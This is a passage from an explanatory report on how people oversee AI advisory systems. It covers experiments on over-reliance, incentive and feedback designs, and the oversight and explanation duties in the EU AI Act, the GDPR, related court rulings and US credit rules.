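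Organisations can also use confidence scores to decide which cases a person should see. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority alone. People judged only 15% of the sentences but were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on those, which accounts for the overall gain of about 1.6 points over the AI alone.

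When the raters also saw search results and quotations, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. However, the researchers collected these ratings later, from a pool that included earlier participants. In the final round, combined accuracy with unassisted but more practised raters reached 90.3%, despite fewer ratings per sentence. Some of the gain credited to the quotations may therefore have come from practice.

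This design saves a lot of time, but people never see the errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI's overall accuracy implies about 236 errors. About 111 of these were among the 280 sentences that people judged, and the other 125 or so were among the sentences accepted without human review. To find such errors, a bank would also have to check some of the AI's confident decisions.

### Splitting and combining advice

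An AI that draws on several kinds of data can show what it concluded from each. A buyer who knows more about a car's condition than its engine could then judge the AI's assessment of the photographs separately from that of the specifications. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw separate assessments overrode less of the AI's wrong advice but followed more of its correct advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%).

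Agreement between the assessments reassured people, although in this experiment it did not indicate whether the advice was right. It may do so in many real systems, so people may have been applying a sensible rule where it did not work. Mishra and colleagues recommend showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and saying what it means for the AI's reliability. Their experiment did not test these changes.

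However, showing disagreement can make people too cautious. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on the AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right.

Combining several kinds of explanation may have a similar effect. One group in the car experiment saw the separate assessments and a written explanation for each, while another saw only the overall advice:

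| What people saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The extra information improved accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the two groups would have been about equally accurate (55.8% and 56.4%). People with the extra information overrode wrong advice less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

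### Fitting the explanation to the user

Another approach is to choose explanations that fit the user's reasoning. Suppose an officer has checked an applicant's income and agrees with the model about it. An explanation could skip the income and point out that the officer and the model disagree about the applicant's time with their employer. Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which people gave an opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed the points where they and the system differed. This led to more appropriate reliance than conventional explanations did, but people had to do more work.

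Fitting an explanation to what people already believe can also hide a fault. If a bank's model relies on an applicant's postcode and the loan officer thinks only about income and missed payments, an explanation limited to the officer's concerns would leave out the postcode, which most needs attention. Explanations are safer when they focus on where the person and the model disagree rather than on reasons the person will find familiar.

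A design can also let people choose how much detail to see. In the experiment with meals, one forcing version gave people a basic form of this control by letting them decide whether to see the AI's suggestion, but it did not differ significantly from the other forcing versions. Mishra and colleagues cite research on medical images in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most, so a single level of detail is unlikely to suit everyone. But newcomers may also be the least able to judge which details they need.

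Letting overseers change a model's reasoning may help them more than showing them more of it. In a study of a concept bottleneck model, seeing its intermediate concepts made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Mishra and colleagues report that agreement matched the model's performance only where people could change the concepts. For example, someone who saw that a model had mistaken a horse for a striped animal could remove "striped" and see whether the answer changed.

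### Paying people to check

Even a well-informed person may have little to gain from checking an AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let γ be the reward for a correct decision, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort needed to work out an answer. A person who wants the best result for themselves will accept the AI's answer if

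**P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)**

Suppose a correct loan decision earns an officer £10, a wrong one costs £10, and investigating the file takes effort that the officer values at £2. An officer who would be right 85% of the time after investigating does at least as well by accepting any AI answer with at least a 75% chance of being right (0.85 − 2/20). Better explanations won't give the officer more incentive to investigate such answers unless they reduce the effort of checking or make the officer more accurate.

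A bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves can make up for the effort. In Holstein's model, when the person and the AI are equally accurate, working out the answer becomes as attractive as accepting the AI's if the bonus is λ divided by the person's chance of being right. For this officer, the bonus would be about £2.35.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images. Everyone saw how confident the AI was and chose either to accept its answer or to work out their own. The researchers compared three pay schemes, all with the same maximum payment:

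| Scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Extra pay for working it out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p when the AI's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the accuracy of the human-AI team. The flat bonus led people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy, probably in part because it also paid them to work on images they should have left to the AI.

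A bank would find such a scheme hard to run. The experiment recorded whether people chose to work out their own answers, but a manager can't easily tell whether an officer who agrees with a model has thought about the case first. The bank also doesn't know which refusals were correct. Paying officers whenever they overruled the model would encourage them to reject good advice.

### Learning where the AI fails

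People may use explanations better if they find out whether the AI was right. If a loan officer learns that many applicants who were refused for being new to their jobs would have repaid, the officer can be more careful the next time the AI gives that reason. Without this feedback, the officer may see hundreds of explanations and never learn which ones to distrust.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session with no practice and never told participants the correct answers. The median number of cases was 30. Only ten studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition.

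When people had both explanations and feedback, the team outperformed the better of the two partners by 0.30 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than the better partner by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference.

These results do not prove that feedback makes explanations useful. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Researchers may also be more likely to give feedback on tasks that are easier to learn. On the other hand, most studies reported only average performance, which may hide improvement in later cases.

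In individual experiments, feedback is not always enough. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues got feedback after every case, but written explanations still did not make them more accurate, perhaps because the cases held too little information to learn from. Berger and colleagues note that people learn best when feedback is quick and accurate and when they can see the features that predict the outcome.

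Training can also teach people directly about an AI's weaknesses. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which explaining these weaknesses improved people's performance at controlling a changing system. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study suggesting that human-AI teams are more likely to outperform either partner alone if people learn their own strengths and the AI's. For example, a bank could show new officers loans that its model had misjudged, such as those to self-employed applicants.

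### How the designs compare

The table compares each design with ordinary AI advice or, in the fact-checking study, with no help. "Unclear" means that evidence is missing or does not separate one effect from another.

| Design | Main evidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues; Schlicker and colleagues | Lower with meals; no benefit with heart sounds | Probably slightly higher | Longer | Lower among people who enjoy mental effort |
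| Evidence for and against each option | Miller (proposal) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably longer | Popular as an idea |
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | No increase | Lower, until raters had more practice | Unclear | Unclear |
| Verdict with confidence score | Jain and colleagues | Higher | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Only unsure cases sent to people | Jain and colleagues | People never see confident errors | People cannot reject confident answers | Shorter | Unclear |
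| Advice split by data source | Mishra and colleagues | Higher | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Split advice with explanations | Mishra and colleagues | Possibly higher | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Discussion of points of disagreement | Study cited by Mishra and colleagues | Unclear, but reliance was more appropriate overall | Unclear | Probably longer | Unclear |
| Advice only on request | Buçinca and colleagues | Lower when pooled with other forcing steps | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
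| Targeted bonus | Holstein and colleagues | Lower | Unclear | Probably longer | Unclear |
| Feedback on outcomes | Berger and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The largest gaps are in the last two columns. A design that catches more errors is of little use if staff switch it off or have no time for it, but few of these experiments show clearly whether either would happen.

### What the better designs share

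The more successful designs give people something to judge for themselves. Quotations helped fact-checkers because they were about the sentence being checked, not the AI's reasons. The warning about apartments with too many bathrooms and the reference picture in the Siemens factory also directed people's attention to the case itself. Designs that mainly add support for the AI's answer, such as confidence scores and assessments that agree with it, tend to make people agree more with both right and wrong advice.

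Directing people's effort to the cases where they can do better than the AI also helps. The targeted bonus worked better than the flat one, and people improved on the fact-checking AI by taking over only the sentences where its confidence was low. Both designs depend on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

The results conflict most over whether people should answer before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first seems to help when people can recognise the right answer once they look for it, but to do little when they are unsure of their own judgement. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so a hospital or bank would have to test the design on its own cases. It would also have to repeat the test as its staff gained experience, because the assistance that helped new fact-checkers did not help experienced ones.

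None of these designs gives an individual a good way to notice that a trusted AI has started to fail. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring it. A hospital that checks 1,000 AI diagnoses against confirmed results could easily see accuracy fall from 96% to 90%. For a doctor who used the AI for ten of those patients, the same fall would mean about one wrong diagnosis instead of about none, and the doctor might never learn which diagnosis was wrong.

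## What does the law ask of explanations and of human overseers?

Laws on explaining AI aim to let the person who oversees a system understand it and to let a person affected by a decision contest it. When a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, the officer needs to know whether to follow the recommendation. The applicant needs to know which facts the bank used and what would have changed the result. The same explanation will rarely serve both, because the applicant can easily spot a false entry in their payment record but has no use for the model's error rate.

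### Informing the overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, university admissions and credit assessment. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. If a bank buys its loan model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

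Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply without using any XAI method. Most of the required information concerns performance, which is also what Lee and See recommended showing to operators. A warning that the model does badly with self-employed applicants may help an officer more than a list of feature shares.

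Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the output, or override it
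- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Explanations appear here only as one possible way to support the third ability. The second ability is a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although there are exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person independently missed 30% of false matches, only 9% would get past both. But more would get past if both people made the same mistake because an image was misleading.

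Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. The article has no rule on how much time an overseer should have. Even a well-trained supervisor who reviews 300 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has only 96 seconds for each.

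Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendment, they only have to support its development and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank that offers its officers a suitable course may have done enough, even if some of them learn little from it. Knowledge of the task, which would come under "competence" in Article 26, seems to matter more than knowledge of AI for noticing a wrong recommendation.

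### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Articles 13, 14 and 26 follow these dates, but Article 4 has applied since February 2025.

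The Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a loan model in 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore keep using it without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

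The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Under Article 22, as it stood in 2025, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

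Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation's preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the preamble is not binding, and the phrase does not appear in the binding articles.

The leading ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had received equal weight. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the score. Dun & Bradstreet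 disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision.

She sued again, and a second Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said this included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. So that she could check the accuracy of this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

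According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been a sufficient explanation by itself.

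The suggestion about different data describes something close to a counterfactual explanation, which feature attributions may not provide. In the earlier loan example, the SHAP share for income wrongly implied that the bank would have refused the applicant even with an average income. To tell the applicant whether a higher income would have changed the decision, the bank has to run the model again with that income.

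A counterfactual alone may not be enough either, because a bank could pick the most flattering of several true ones. The court requires a company to describe which data it used and how, which should make leaving out the others harder to defend.

According to the data-protection site datenschutz notizen, the judgment refers to "the procedure and principles actually applied". This wording comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A bank that gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation has not described what it did, though the applicant is unlikely to find out.

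A regulator or court may be able to see more than the person asking for an explanation. Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that objects on this ground must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access as a general rule just because a trade secret is at stake.

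### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR rules on automated decisions fit poorly with human-AI teams because they cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the bank can argue that the rules do not apply. Applicants could then lose the rules' protection even if the officer approves every recommendation in a few seconds, without any real review.

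The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. That covers a bank that relies heavily on an agency's score. It is less clear whether the ruling also applies when a bank's officers rely heavily on the bank's own model.

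Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a person made it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and it does not cover critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

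XAI can supply only part of such an explanation. If an officer refuses a loan partly because of the model's score and partly because of something in the applicant's letter, both are main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart explains only the score, so the bank would also need a record of the officer's reasons.

It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, and any credit model in use today was installed before December 2027. Read literally, the exemption would make Article 86 of little use until then, although a court might interpret it differently.

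A French law from 2016 also covers decisions in which an algorithm only assists a human decision-maker. It requires public bodies to disclose, on request, how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, where the data came from and, where appropriate, how it weighted the data in the case of the person affected.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, applicants have a right to know why a lender refused them credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific, principal reasons. It may not simply tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons from a standard set, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limits.

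A loan officer who uses a scorecard can read the reasons for a decision directly from it. With an opaque model, the lender needs a post-hoc method to find them, and different methods can give different reasons. Four methods disagreed about why a network had predicted diabetes for one patient, and they could also disagree about why a model refused an applicant. The lender would then have several lists of "principal" reasons to choose from.

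The US notice also gives people less information than the explanation the Court of Justice described. An applicant who learns that their card balances were too high does not learn how far the balances would have to fall. Some applicants may not even get the reasons, because a lender can leave them out of the notice and instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

### What an explanation cannot do for an applicant

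The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a right to an explanation is the best remedy. They argue that people harmed by an algorithm usually want someone to act, and an explanation doesn't force anyone to. Such a right also relies on individuals to find problems, though they see only their own case. A loan applicant who learns they were refused because of a short job history can't tell whether the bank overlooked the same fact for applicants from richer districts. An auditor could find out by comparing the model's inputs and outputs for thousands of people, without explanations of individual decisions.

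Explanations can still help applicants. They are better than audits at exposing false facts, because some errors are visible only to the person concerned, such as somebody else's missed payment on their record. Audits are better at finding unfair patterns, so a legal system has reason to require both.

### Does requiring an overseer make a system safer?

Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. They can legitimise flawed systems, because an organisation can point to the person checking the decisions to justify using a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. They can also shift blame for errors to that person. If a supervisor with 96 seconds per case approves an unfair refusal, the bank can say that a trained employee made the decision, and the company that built the model may face no scrutiny.

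Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar case about government agencies in the US, where several states now require human review. He warns that review can become "procedural theater" and that explanations may serve mainly as "a compliance ritual". He also reports that, in his own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When these systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for this result, so the size of the effect is unclear.

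One reply to Green is that oversight can work if the overseer has what the job requires. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to a loan officer and compares them with the AI Act:

| Condition | What it means for a loan officer | What the AI Act requires | Does an explanation provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change or stop a decision | Ability to override and interrupt; authority | No |
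| Access to relevant information | Knows enough about the case and the model to judge the output | Transparency; help with interpreting outputs | Partly, if it is accurate |
| Self-control | Can stay attentive and act on what they notice | Awareness of automation bias; "necessary support" | No |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to find errors, not just finish the pile | Nothing specific in these articles | No |

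Explanations directly serve only the second condition. They could reduce the attention a task takes, as when a heatmap shortens a search, or increase it, as when there is a page of reasons to read.

A weakness in one condition limits the benefit of improving the others. Suppose an officer always has the power to reverse a wrong refusal, has the information needed to recognise it 80% of the time, is attentive enough 50% of the time, and is willing to challenge the model 90% of the time. If these are independent, the officer corrects 36% of wrong refusals (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). A perfect explanation, which gave the officer the necessary information every time, would raise this to only 45%. Giving the officer enough time to be attentive 80% of the time would raise it to about 58% with the same explanation. The figures are invented, but they show why a bank should find out which condition is weakest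 before it pays for XAI.

Green's objection and this reply are compatible, since both imply that appointing an overseer achieves little by itself, but they differ over how much a legal requirement can achieve. The AI Act requires more than a person's presence, since people must be able to oversee a system "effectively" and have authority and support. But Articles 4, 13, 14 and 26 do not require a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. A bank could therefore meet every formal requirement with an officer who misses nearly all of the system's errors.

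Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. A bank could do this by slipping recommendations it knows are wrong into an officer's normal work and counting how many the officer rejects. Regulators could ask for these results as evidence that oversight is effective, although nobody knows yet how strictly they will enforce the Act.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

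Most research on overseers consists of short experiments, which reveal little about doing the job for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The 159 students on the course discussed their exercises with an AI assistant. Alongside their teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

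The AI Act classes educational systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, evaluate learning or monitor students for cheating, so the assistant probably would not qualify. But the tutors' work resembled what many overseers will do as AI systems handle more tasks than people can check in real time. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and the tutors had to skip most of them.

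The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked. Their main complaint was that the work was repetitive. They called it "boring" and "like a chore", and one eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations.

The tutors also could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once, in week nine. In terms of the four conditions, the tutors could read the full conversations but had little causal power, and this weakened their motivation. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

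In week nine, the researchers also added five features to the software, which let tutors filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive comments on their feedback and message students. Tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing, which gave them a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot solve this if the overseer's work has no visible effect on the system.

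The tutors did want to understand the assistant better, so explanations might have helped somewhat. Several enjoyed learning from it how to help students themselves, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn their standards from a system become less able to judge it independently. A loan officer who learned to assess loans from the bank's model would have the same problem.

The study is limited to eight people on one course, who used the new features for only about three weeks. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, so it can't show that bored overseers miss more errors.

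It did reveal a problem that neither explanations nor software can fix. The tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, such as how much help it should give. One tutor realised that he had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but they can do that only if they know what the system is supposed to do. Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the system, such as the teaching team or the provider, has to set that standard. Otherwise each overseer has to decide for the conversations they open.
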